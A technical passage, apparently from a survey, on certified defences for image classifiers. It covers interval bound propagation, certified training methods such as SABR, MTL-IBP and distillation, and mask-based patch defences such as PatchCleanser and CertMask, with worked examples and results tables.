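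Clean accuracy can fall for two separate reasons. The threat set may make some useful features unreliable, so that no robust model can depend on them. The bound may also include outputs that no allowed image produces, and the model is then trained to guard against those too. A tighter bound can recover only the accuracy lost for the second reason.

### Features that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues gave the standard example of useful but unreliable features in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The classifier sees one strong feature and d weak ones:

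x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x(d+1) drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1

Suppose p is 0.95, d is 100 and η is 0.2. A single weak feature has the right sign only 58% of the time, but the average of all 100 has the right sign 97.7% of the time. The best classifier combines the weak features with the strong one and is right 99.2% of the time.

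An attacker who can move every feature by up to 0.4 can't change the sign of the strong feature, because it starts at +1 or −1. But the attacker can move the means of the weak features from 0.2y to −0.2y, so that together they point to the wrong label. The accuracy of the combined classifier then drops to about 10%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

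No other classifier can avoid this trade-off. The attack gives one class's weak features exactly the distribution they normally have in the other class, leaving only the strong feature different. This makes any input at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely among attacked examples of one class as among ordinary examples of the other. The classifier has to give that input a single label, so if it classifies the attacked example correctly, it misclassifies the ordinary one. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19 times the clean error rate. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however it is trained or verified.

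The example proves that a threat set can reduce clean accuracy by itself, but it does not show how much of the drop in accuracy on real photographs is due to the threat set.

### Outputs that no input produces

IBP can overestimate the range of a network's outputs even when the network is very small. If a network computes relu(x) − relu(x) for an input x between −1 and 1, its true output is always 0. But IBP gives each relu(x) the interval [0, 1], so it gives the difference the interval [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. Many units in real networks partly cancel one another, and IBP doesn't account for that cancellation either.

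The errors compound with depth. Suppose a and b each range over [−1, 1]. One layer computes (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2, and the next takes the sum and difference of those results, which returns a and b. IBP finds intervals of [−1, 1] after the first layer but [−2, 2] after the second, although the true range is still [−1, 1]. Each further pair of layers doubles the width, so after ten pairs the intervals are 1,024 times as wide as the true ranges. Researchers call this the wrapping effect, because each layer tilts the set of possible values and IBP then wraps the tilted set in an upright box. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), Mao and co-workers traced the looseness of IBP on trained networks to this effect.

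*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) measured how fast the intervals grow. Most linear and convolutional layers widened them by a factor of 10 to 100, while a ReLU layer only halves very wide intervals. Some of this widening reflects a real spread in the true outputs, but the overall growth is exponential in depth.

Training can narrow the intervals in two main ways: by shrinking the weights, since the radius after a linear layer is |W| r, and by turning off ReLU units. A unit that stays off for every allowed image outputs zero, so its interval has no width. Müller and colleagues found signs of the second effect on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In an IBP-trained network, 26.2% of ReLU units were on for a typical image, compared with 36.5% in a network trained on PGD perturbations. Only 1.2% of the IBP network's units could switch between on and off within the bounds, compared with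 65.5% of the PGD network's. Small weights and inactive units make a network easy to certify but less able to tell images apart.

In principle, IBP can certify a network without a loss of clean accuracy. Baader and co-workers proved in 2020 that IBP-certifiable networks can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The difficulty is finding such networks by training.

### How much each cause costs

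*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives a rough idea of the two drawbacks by comparing pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture and threat set. In each pair, De Palma trained one network on PGD perturbations and the other to be certifiable, using the first as a teacher. AutoAttack, in the fourth column, is a standard collection of strong attacks. The certified figures are for the first 500 test images.

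| ε | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 8/255, the certified network has 23 percentage points less clean accuracy than the adversarially trained one and is slightly easier to attack. Most of that loss therefore seems to come from making robustness provable rather than from making the network robust. At 2/255, the clean accuracy gap is less than seven points. This attribution is approximate because nobody has proved that the adversarially trained networks are as robust as AutoAttack suggests. If a better attack broke them, more of the loss would be attributable to the threat set.

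### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

The obvious remedy is to use tighter bounds, such as the linear bounds in PREMAP2, which preserve some of the cancellation that IBP misses. For relu(x) with x in [−1, 1], the DeepZ method bounds the output between the lines x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. In relu(x) − relu(x), the x/2 terms cancel and leave the interval [−0.5, 0.5], which is half as wide as IBP's.

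In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared IBP with four tighter bounds. They measured tightness by counting how many images each bound could certify on an ordinary network as ε grew. They then trained new networks with each bound and certified each network with the bound used to train it. The table shows the results for convolutional networks on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255.

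| Bound used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Ran out of memory |

IBP, the loosest bound, trained the best networks. The other tests had one small exception, on a dataset of clothing images, but no tighter bound beat IBP consistently.

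hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet it gave worse results. This is a paradox because a strictly tighter bound certifies every image that the looser one certifies, for any network. Jovanović and colleagues proved that the best possible network for the tighter bound is at least as good. Gradient descent must therefore be failing to find the better networks.

They point to two properties that make the search harder. One is discontinuity. CROWN uses either zero or the unit's input as the lower limit for a ReLU unit, depending on the range of the input. Suppose a network outputs relu(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and an adjustable weight w. CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1 when w is zero or negative, but it drops to almost 0 as soon as w becomes positive, even though the true minimum stays at 1. Gradient descent relies on local slopes, and the slope on one side of such a jump contains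 no information about the bound on the other side.

The other property is sensitivity to small changes in the weights. DeepZ has no jumps, but the slope of its lines is a ratio of earlier bounds, and each layer combines many of these ratios. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, IBP's bounds change in straight segments, while DeepZ's can follow ratios of polynomials whose degree may reach 60,000 in a network with three linear layers of 100 units. Such a curve can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

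Every tighter bound in the table has at least one of these problems, and IBP has neither. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, since there are only five bounds and they differ in other ways. When Jovanović and colleagues modified the bounds to remove one problem, they often made another worse, and none of the modified bounds beat IBP. Tighter bounds did help when they held everything else fixed. They padded IBP's intervals by a constant before each ReLU layer, and certified accuracy on MNIST fell from 85.4% with a padding of 0.01 to 80.0% with 1 and 45.4% with 3.

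*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) smooths the training loss so that gradient descent can use tight bounds. Most of the best-performing methods instead keep IBP and change what they apply it to.

### Training on small boxes

Müller and colleagues kept the loose bound but applied it to a much smaller box. Their method, SABR, begins each training step with a PGD attack over the whole threat set and keeps the image with the highest loss. It draws a box around this image that is a fraction λ of the threat set's width. If the box extends beyond the threat set, SABR moves its centre inwards until it fits. SABR then uses IBP to propagate the small box through the network, and the resulting bounds go into the usual loss.

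Suppose a pixel has the value 100 on the 256-level scale and the attacker may change it by up to 8, so the full interval runs from 92 to 108. With λ = 0.25, the small interval extends 2 levels either side of its centre. If PGD chooses 108, the centre moves in to 106, and the method runs IBP on the interval from 104 to 108. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary IBP training, and as λ approaches zero it becomes adversarial training.

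The small box always contains the image that PGD found, but it leaves out almost all of the rest of the threat set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with λ = 0.05, which Müller and colleagues used for one of their networks, the box fills 0.05^3072 of the set's volume. A low loss on the box proves nothing about the rest. Covering the whole set with small boxes is also impractical. Chiang and colleagues needed only 784 boxes for patches, but when every pixel can change slightly, it would take 2^3072 boxes even if each were half the full width.

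SABR makes the bounds much tighter. Müller and colleagues proved that when the inputs to a ReLU layer are more often negative than positive, as in trained networks, the average output interval grows more than proportionally with the input interval. This happens because a wide interval turns on many inactive units that a narrow one would leave off. Shrinking the box by a factor of ten therefore shrinks the final bounds by more than ten, which reduces the pressure to suppress the weights. Consistent with this, SABR's gradients were closer to those of ordinary training, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.56 for IBP (1 means the gradients point the same way).

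On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.24% clean and 62.84% certified accuracy, compared with 66.84% and 52.85% for the best IBP results at the time. At 8/255 the gains were much smaller, from 48.94% to 52.38% clean and from 34.97% to 35.13% certified.

These certificates cover the full threat set. After training, Müller and colleagues checked every test image with MN-BaB, a precise verifier that, like PREMAP2, splits the problem by whether individual ReLU units are on or off. For IBP-trained networks, precise and crude verifiers certified about the same number of images. As λ fell, however, the number that IBP could certify dropped quickly, while the number that MN-BaB could certify rose and then fell. Small-box training thus moves part of the work from training to verification. The results also show that much of the pressure towards small weights in IBP training was unnecessary for provable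 robustness.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, reached similar results without any small boxes. Their method MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss from a PGD-style attack, which may be too low, and the IBP loss, which may be too high:

L = (1 − α) L(attack) + α L(IBP)

A second method, CC-IBP, averages the margins first and then computes the loss once:

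m = (1 − α) m(attack) + α m(IBP)

Suppose there are two labels, the attacked image has a margin of 1, and IBP's lower bound on the margin is −3. The attack loss is log(1 + e^−1) = 0.31 and the IBP loss is log(1 + e^3) = 3.05. With α = 0.1, MTL-IBP has a loss of 0.59, while CC-IBP has an average margin of 0.6 and a loss of 0.44. Both losses are below log 2. A pure IBP loss below log 2 would certify the image, but the IBP margin here is negative, so IBP does not certify it. As with SABR, a verifier has to provide the guarantee after training.

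De Palma and colleagues call a loss expressive if adjusting a single parameter raises it continuously from the attack loss to the bound loss. They prove that SABR's loss has this property too, and argue that it explains the success of all these methods. They think the trainer's ability to choose how much of the bound to include matters more than the exact formula.

They also found that a loss closer to the true worst case did not necessarily train a better network. This counts against part of the original reasoning for SABR, that a small box around an attacked image gives a good estimate of the worst-case loss. The more convincing explanation is that including a little of the bound in the loss is enough to keep a network verifiable, and including any more reduces accuracy.

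Verifying a network after training can be slow. In the 2026 experiments, De Palma allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds per image, and acknowledges that such verifiers are too slow to check inputs as they arrive in a real-time system. Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so a user who wants a proof for each new image may have to wait minutes for it, or accept lower clean accuracy from a network that can be certified with bounds that are quick to compute.

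### Comparing whole trade-offs

All of these methods have settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report only one setting per method. That makes it hard to tell whether one method is better than another or was just set to a different balance or tuned more carefully. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compared whole Pareto fronts instead. A setting is on a method's Pareto front if no other setting of that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

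They ran an automated search of 300 trials for each method and threat set, covering λ, α and general settings such as the learning rate. To save time, they judged the trials with fast verifiers and used a precise one only for networks on the resulting front.

The older methods improved most. CROWN-IBP starts training with a tighter bound and gradually moves to IBP. At 2/255, its clean accuracy rose from the published 71.52% to 76.78%, and its certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 59.86%. Plain IBP rose from 66.84% to 71.40% clean and from 52.85% to 55.54% certified, largely because the better settings gave more weight to the ordinary loss on clean images. Poor tuning had therefore caused some of the loss in clean accuracy that earlier papers attributed to loose bounds.

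At a perturbation size of 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP still beat the older methods everywhere on the front. SABR was generally better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP certified slightly more inputs. Progress has nearly stalled at 8/255, where all four methods had points on the joint front, and plain IBP and CROWN-IBP were among the best choices for high clean accuracy.

Researchers in this field often tune their settings on the same test images that they use for the final results. Kaulen and colleagues did this in their main comparison so that their figures would be comparable with earlier ones. When they tuned on separate images at 2/255, every front got worse, so published figures, including theirs, are somewhat too high.

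### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks have good clean accuracy but almost no certificates. Two papers from 2026 use them as teachers in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs or internal values.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, works on features, the values just before the last linear layer. IBP gives an interval for each of the student's features over the whole threat set. CC-Dist narrows this interval towards the student's value on an attacked image, using the same α as CC-IBP. It then penalises the squared distance between the teacher's value on the clean image and the farther end of the narrowed interval, and adds this penalty to the CC-IBP loss.

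Over six training runs at 2/255, the penalty raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 54.13% to 55.18%, but the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from the variation between runs. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, which imitates the teacher's output probabilities instead of its features. It keeps the form of MTL-IBP but replaces the attack loss:

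L = (1 − α) KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image) + α L(IBP)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives one label nine times the probability of another, the divergence is smallest when the student's margin between them is log 9, or about 2.2. The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, which probably conflicts with a bound that favours small weights.

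This works only if the student is trained on attacked images. In a test at 8/255 without the IBP term, a student trained to imitate a robust teacher only on clean images reached 81.32% clean accuracy but 0.52% under AutoAttack.

With the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT certified 65.20% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and CC-Dist certified 59.80%, although CC-Dist had higher clean accuracy. But those settings came from AD-CERT, and CC-Dist certified more than 64% in De Palma's experiments. Most of the gap may therefore come from the choice of teacher and settings. Comparing Pareto fronts is meant to solve this problem, but nobody has yet compared these two methods that way.

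### CIFAR-10 figures in 2026

The table lists clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The retuned rows show one setting from each front that Kaulen and colleagues found, and the CC-Dist row gives averages over six runs.

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2021 settings | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| IBP, retuned | 71.40% | 55.54% | 52.59% | 35.09% |
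| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.78% | 59.86% | 55.11% | 33.77% |
| SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

The newest networks lose accuracy mainly because they are trained to be verifiable, and failed proofs account for little of the remaining loss. At 8/255, AD-CERT's network classified 36.69% of images correctly under AutoAttack, less than one point above its certified accuracy, so a perfect verifier could raise the certified figure by less than one point. The network's adversarially trained teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy, about 20 points more than the network itself.

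SortNet, which Zhang and co-workers published in 2022, avoids part of this problem at 8/255. Its architecture limits how far any output can move when the pixels change, so no loose intervals build up from layer to layer. Its certified accuracy is over four points higher than the best ReLU network's at 8/255, though well behind at 2/255. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

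The gains from small boxes, mixed losses and teachers are largest when the attacker can change each pixel least. A patch attacker controls only a few pixels but can set each to any value, so the results at 2/255 are weak evidence that the same methods would make interval training work well against patches.

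## Masks that cover every patch location

An interval certificate bounds every effect a patch could have inside the network, and these bounds loosen from layer to layer. PatchCleanser instead hides the patch before the image reaches the network. If a mask covers the whole patch, the network receives the same masked image whatever pixels the attacker chose. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they prepare a set of masks such that at least one covers the whole patch at any possible location.

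### How wide the masks must be

Xiang and colleagues call a mask set M R-covering if, for every patch region in R, at least one mask hides the whole region. A mask m, like a region r in the threat set, is a grid with 0 at the pixels it hides and 1 elsewhere. The condition is therefore

for every r in R there is an m in M with m[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] at every pixel (i, j)

A 5×5 patch has 784 possible positions, and one mask for each would cover them all. But the certificate requires a prediction for every pair of masks, and 784 masks form more than 300,000 pairs. Using fewer, larger masks reduces the number of pairs and still covers every position.

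To see how large they must be, take a single row of pixels, a patch of width p, and masks that start at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, where s is the stride. Pick the last mask that starts at or before the patch. It starts at most s − 1 pixels too early, because otherwise the next mask would also start at or before the patch. In the worst case the mask uses up s − 1 pixels before it reaches the patch and needs p more to hide it, so the mask width must be

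m = p + s − 1

If the masks were one pixel narrower, a patch that starts s − 1 pixels after the start of one mask would extend past the end of that mask, and the next mask would start one pixel too late to cover the whole patch. The same reasoning applies separately to rows and columns, so square masks of width m cover square patches of width p.

In practice, the defender first chooses a number of masks that fits the compute budget. For k masks along each side of an image n pixels wide and a patch p pixels wide, Xiang and colleagues set the stride to (n − p + 1)/k, rounded up. For a 5×5 patch on a 32×32 image with k = 6, the stride is 28/6, rounded up to 5, and the masks are 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 23. The last mask would start at 25, but it is moved back to stay inside the image. A patch that occupies pixels 9 to 13, for example, fits under the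 mask that covers pixels 5 to 13.

Six positions in each direction make 36 masks, each hiding 81 pixels, or 7.9% of the image. They form 630 pairs of different masks. Each mask can also be paired with itself, which has the same effect as using it once, so there are 666 pairs in total.

The superset here is the set of all images that differ from x only inside one of the 36 masks. It contains every image made by placing a 5×5 patch on x, along with some images with larger changes, such as a 9×9 patch that lines up with a mask.

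### Two rounds of masking

When the defender applies each mask once, at least one of the 36 masked images is free of the patch, but the defender doesn't know which. Part or all of the patch may remain visible in most of the others, and an attacker may get those to agree on a wrong label, so a simple majority vote is not safe. PatchCleanser therefore adds a second round:

1. Run the network on all 36 one-mask images. If the predictions agree, return that label.
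2. Otherwise, find the most common label. For each mask that gave a different label, keep that mask in place and add each of the 36 masks in turn. If all 36 predictions agree, return their label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first step.

Suppose a sticker on a photo of a dog makes the model classify most of the masked images as "cat", while one mask gives "dog" and another gives "fox". The "dog" mask hides the sticker, so a second mask only hides a bit more of the dog and the prediction stays the same. The "fox" mask leaves the sticker partly visible. When one of the second masks hides it, the prediction changes to "dog" and the defence discards "fox".

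### Why the certificate holds

Suppose the network predicts the correct label y for all 666 one-mask and two-mask versions of a clean image x. Xiang and colleagues prove that PatchCleanser then returns y for every patched image x′ in the threat set.

The mask set is R-covering, so some mask m* hides the patch in x′. The images x and x′ differ only inside the patch, and they become identical once m* is applied. Any prediction on x′ that uses m*, alone or with another mask, is therefore one of the 666 predictions on x, and so it is y. This rules out a wrong answer at each of the three steps:

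- If the first step returns a label, all 36 masks agreed on it. One of them is m*, which gives y.
- If the second step returns a label, every second mask agreed on it. One of them is m*, which again gives y.
- If the third step returns a label other than y, then m* disagreed with the most common label in the first step. The second step must have tested m*, found that all its two-mask predictions were y, and returned y. The defence would never have reached the third step.

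The argument makes no assumption about the patch's content, the attack algorithm or the network's architecture. It also needs no bounds, since each of the 666 predictions comes from running the network normally on a masked image. However, a single wrong prediction among the 666 leaves an image uncertified, even if no attacker could exploit that error with a patch.

### Accuracy and computing time

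PatchCleanser, using a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, reached 98.7% clean and 89.1% certified accuracy against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10. BagCert had certified 60% of these images, and the best interval-trained network about 30%. Some of this gap is due to the transformer, which scores 99.0% with no defence, well above the interval-trained architecture. But the method's main advantage over both earlier defences is that it can use such a network. On ImageNet, with patches covering 2% of the image, the transformer had 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy, compared with 84.8% clean accuracy without the defence.

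Masking slows inference. Xiang and colleagues measured 16.7 milliseconds per ImageNet image for the undefended transformer and 672.4 milliseconds with 36 masks. Using four masks reduced the time to 78.8 milliseconds but also lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. By the width formula, each of the four masks must be 128 pixels wide to cover a 32-pixel patch, compared with 64 pixels when there are 36 masks.

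### Training on masked images

The proof applies to any network, and training only affects how many images meet its condition. The defender just needs to train the network to classify images with one or two known regions masked, without anticipating any particular patch.

Xiang and colleagues do this with Cutout, which blanks out two 128×128 squares at random places in each 224×224 training image. Cutout raised the certified accuracy of ResNet, a convolutional network, from 39.4% to 78.8% on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, certified accuracy rose from 0.9% to 65.3%. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 94.3% to 97.8%, because the defence masks even clean images before classifying them.

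PatchCleanser can certify very few images without such training. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 43 classes of German traffic signs. The paper used the 5×5 patch and 36 masks from the example above for a small convolutional network, and a scaled-up version of the same layout for a ResNet-50. With normal training, the defence certified 1.7% of images for the small network and 4.8% for the ResNet-50.

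This happened because the central masks hid the symbol in the middle of the sign. The small network's error rate was about 3% with a mask at the border of the image, but between 50% and 59% with each of the four central masks. Signs for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

Saxena and colleagues then trained on pairs of the defence's own masks, which they call mask-aware training. They minimised

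E over (x, y) of E over (i, j) of L(θ, x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ, y)

and drew the pair (i, j) afresh for each training image. The second mask is equally likely to be any of the 36. Half the time the first mask comes from the central 4×4 block of the grid, and otherwise it too can be any of the 36, so about 72% of first masks are central instead of 44%. The table shows the results. In the last two columns, the images carry adversarial patches.

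| Network | Training | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Certified | Patched, undefended | Patched, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small | Mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

Certified accuracy rose by more than 50 points, while defended clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points for the small network and 2.4 for the ResNet-50. The loss in clean accuracy is larger when measured against an undefended, normally trained ResNet-50, which gets 99.2% of clean signs right, 5.5 points more than the defended mask-aware one. More than half of that difference comes from the masking itself.

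The training objective only averages over random mask pairs, but the guarantee comes from the full check after training, as it does with the random-location training of Chiang and colleagues.

Saxena and colleagues evaluated only 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and trained each network once. Sampling error on 2,000 images is about one percentage point, far too little to explain the gain, but a second training run might give somewhat different figures. All the patches were digital, so the experiment did not test the effects of printing, lighting or camera angle.

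The attack in the last two columns was also weak. It optimised each patch at one random location against the undefended network, ignoring the masks. The defended ResNet-50 would therefore score somewhere between the certified 60.0% and the measured 85.7% against the best possible patch.

A more serious problem is that Saxena and colleagues' baseline, which they label the original PatchCleanser, is a normally trained network, whereas Xiang and colleagues train with Cutout by default. The table shows that training on masked images is essential for traffic signs, but not that the defence's own masks work better than Cutout's random squares.

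### Random masks and worst-case masks

Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) made that comparison on other datasets in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*. They trained the same networks with several methods of choosing the masks. One method drew random pairs from the defence's own set. Another searched for the pair that most increases the loss, which is the min-max objective applied to masks. With 36 masks, finding the exact maximum takes 666 predictions.

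Doing this for every training image still takes a lot of computation, so Saha and colleagues propose a shortcut called Greedy Cutout. It tries every mask once, keeps the one with the highest loss, and then tries adding each of the remaining masks, which takes 71 predictions. A faster version begins each round with nine large masks, 100 pixels wide. It finds the one with the highest loss, then tries only the four smaller masks, 69 pixels wide, that together cover it. This version takes 26 predictions and gives two training images, one with large masks and one with small ones.

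The table gives certified accuracy for a vision transformer with 36 masks at test time. The patches cover 3% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other datasets.

| Masks used in training | Extra predictions per image | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 0 | 58.1% | 87.9% | 69.1% | 67.5% |
| Random pairs from the defence's masks | 0 | 58.3% | 88.4% | 68.5% | 67.7% |
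| Greedy Cutout, fast version | 26 | 62.3% | 92.0% | 74.5% | 76.8% |
| Exact worst pair | 666 | Not run | 89.5% | 70.2% | 78.1% |

Random pairs from the defence's own masks did about as well as Cutout, so matching the training masks to the test masks has little value in itself. Choosing harmful masks helped by four to nine points on every dataset. Clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.0% on ImageNet and hardly changed on the other datasets.

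The exact worst pair was not always the best choice, even though it matches the min-max objective most closely. On CIFAR-10 it gave 89.5%, while the greedy search over the same masks, which used 71 predictions, gave 91.8%. De Palma and colleagues found something similar with interval bounds.

Greedy Cutout gained most on house numbers, where a mask can hide the one symbol that matters. The same can happen on traffic signs, so it would probably help there too. Mask-aware training already does some of what Greedy Cutout does by manually favoring central masks, which cause the errors.

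### One round of masking in CertMask

The number of predictions PatchCleanser needs to certify an image grows with the square of the number of masks. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) aim to make it grow only linearly by using a single round of masking. Their masks overlap so that at least k of them cover any given patch, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly k times, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

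Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% certified accuracy for a vision transformer on ImageNet with patches covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. They also report slightly higher clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with 2.4% patches, they report 96.4% certified accuracy, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser.

The saving in computation is less clear, because covering every patch six times takes many more masks. A mask of width M hides a patch of width p only if the patch's centre falls in the middle M − p pixels of the mask. To cover each location a times horizontally and b times vertically, with k = a × b, Lyu and colleagues need

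(a · n / (M − p), rounded up) × (b · n / (M − p), rounded up)

masks on an image n pixels wide. For a patch covering 3% of an ImageNet image, p is about 39. They use masks 56 pixels wide with a = 3 and b = 2, so the formula gives 40 × 27 = 1,080 masks. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 36 predictions when they all agree and at most 666 when they don't. CertMask is cheaper for the same number of masks, but at these settings it uses 30 times as many.

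The guarantee in *CertMask* also has a gap. The paper's four theorems establish how many masks it takes to cover every patch k times, but none proves that the voting rule then returns the right label, and coverage alone doesn't ensure that it will. Suppose six masks hide the patch completely and give the correct label, "dog", while a seventh leaves a thin strip of the patch visible and also gives "dog". If the remaining masks all give "cat", no label appears exactly six times, and CertMask returns "cat".

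A single round of masking can guarantee that an attack is detectable. If every one-mask prediction on the clean image is correct, any successful attack with a patch within the assumed size will leave some of the predictions different from the others. Minority Reports, a defence from 2020, works this way. When Xiang and colleagues ran it on ImageNet with 2% patches, it certified 74.3% of images for detection, close to CertMask's 75.5%. However, an attacker can force a detection system to raise an alarm every time and never give an answer.

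Xiang and colleagues had already described a second round that takes less computation and does have a proof. When a candidate mask and a challenger mask give different labels, their "challenger" method applies both masks together. It keeps the challenger if the new label matches the challenger's, and otherwise keeps the candidate. On a certifiable image, this comparison never eliminates a mask that hides the patch, because adding any second mask still gives the correct label. Each comparison eliminates one mask, so 36 masks need at most 71 predictions. The certificate covers the same images as before, but clean accuracy is slightly lower.

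### Larger patches and wrong guesses about size

In all of these defences, the defender must assume a maximum patch size. With a fixed number of masks, a larger assumed patch means larger masks, which hide more of the object. The table lists the mask widths that the width formula gives for 36 masks on a 224×224 image, and the certified accuracy of PatchCleanser's vision transformer on ImageNet.

| Assumed patch | Mask width | Share of the image under one mask | Certified accuracy |
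|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 64 | 8% | 62.1% |
| 39×39 | 69 | 9% | 59.0% |
| 64×64 | 90 | 16% | 46.1% |
| 112×112 | 130 | 34% | 20.5% |

Clean accuracy declines much more slowly and is still above 80% for the 112×112 patch. The defence needs only enough correct predictions to choose the right label for a clean image, but all 666 must be correct for it to certify the image. For a 192×192 patch, however, each mask hides more than three-quarters of the image, and clean accuracy drops to 0.1%, the level of random guessing.

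Overestimating the patch size therefore does fairly little harm. A defender who prepares for a 64×64 patch when the real one is 32×32 loses little clean accuracy but certifies about 46% of images instead of 62%.

Underestimating the patch size removes the guarantee. If the patch in the 32×32 example is 6×6 instead of 5×5, the 9-pixel masks still hide it completely at 529 of its 729 possible positions. At the other 200, where it starts at pixel 4, 9, 14 or 19 in at least one direction, part of the patch shows whichever mask the defender applies. The patch could then affect every prediction, and the attacker may be able to make the predictions under all 36 masks agree on a wrong label, which the defence would return in the first step. A visible strip one pixel wide may be too little to fool the network in practice, but the attacker can choose any of the 200 positions, and the certificate no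 longer rules out a successful attack at any of them.

The defender can also widen R to include other patch shapes or multiple patches. Xiang and colleagues covered every rectangle of up to 1% of the image's pixels by building masks for six rectangles, from 5×224 to 224×5. On 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 68.2% for a 1% square and 49.8% for the full set of rectangles. For two 1% squares, the defender has to hide two regions at once and check combinations of up to four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single 2% square.

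Defences that don't assume a patch size avoid this problem but lose the proof of robustness. Mehrotra and colleagues compared their concept-based blurring with PatchCleanser on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet. Against patches covering 3% of the image, blurring recovered 95.9% of successfully attacked images and PatchCleanser recovered 90.3%. However, they had reduced PatchCleanser's mask setting from six to three, which makes each mask larger, and the patches did not target either defence.

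The same trade-off appears when the output is a movement instead of a label. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses covering masks to protect robots that act on camera images and written instructions. Movements seldom match exactly, so the certificate requires the masked predictions to stay within a tolerance set from episodes without an attack. In simulation, enlarging the masks or the patch size they had to cover lowered both the share of tasks the robot completed and the share it completed with a certificate. On a real robot arm, a patch cut success from 90% to 40%. The defence raised it to 60%, and half of the successful runs had a certificate, though these figures come from only ten trials. The certificate guarantees movements close to those the robot would make with the patch hidden, which is not always enough to complete the task.

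### Images that may already carry a patch

PatchCleanser's certificate starts from a clean image with a known label. Researchers can use it on a test set to estimate how often the defence will hold, but a deployed system receives images that may already carry a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked what happens if the system runs the check on such an image, using the network's prediction on the unmasked image in place of the true label.

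For any image that PatchCleanser would have certified when clean, a patch that changes the network's unmasked prediction provably also makes the check fail. One of the masks hides the patch and restores the original label, so at least one masked prediction differs from the unmasked one. PatchCleanser still returns the right label in these cases, but it can't confirm to the user that the label is safe.

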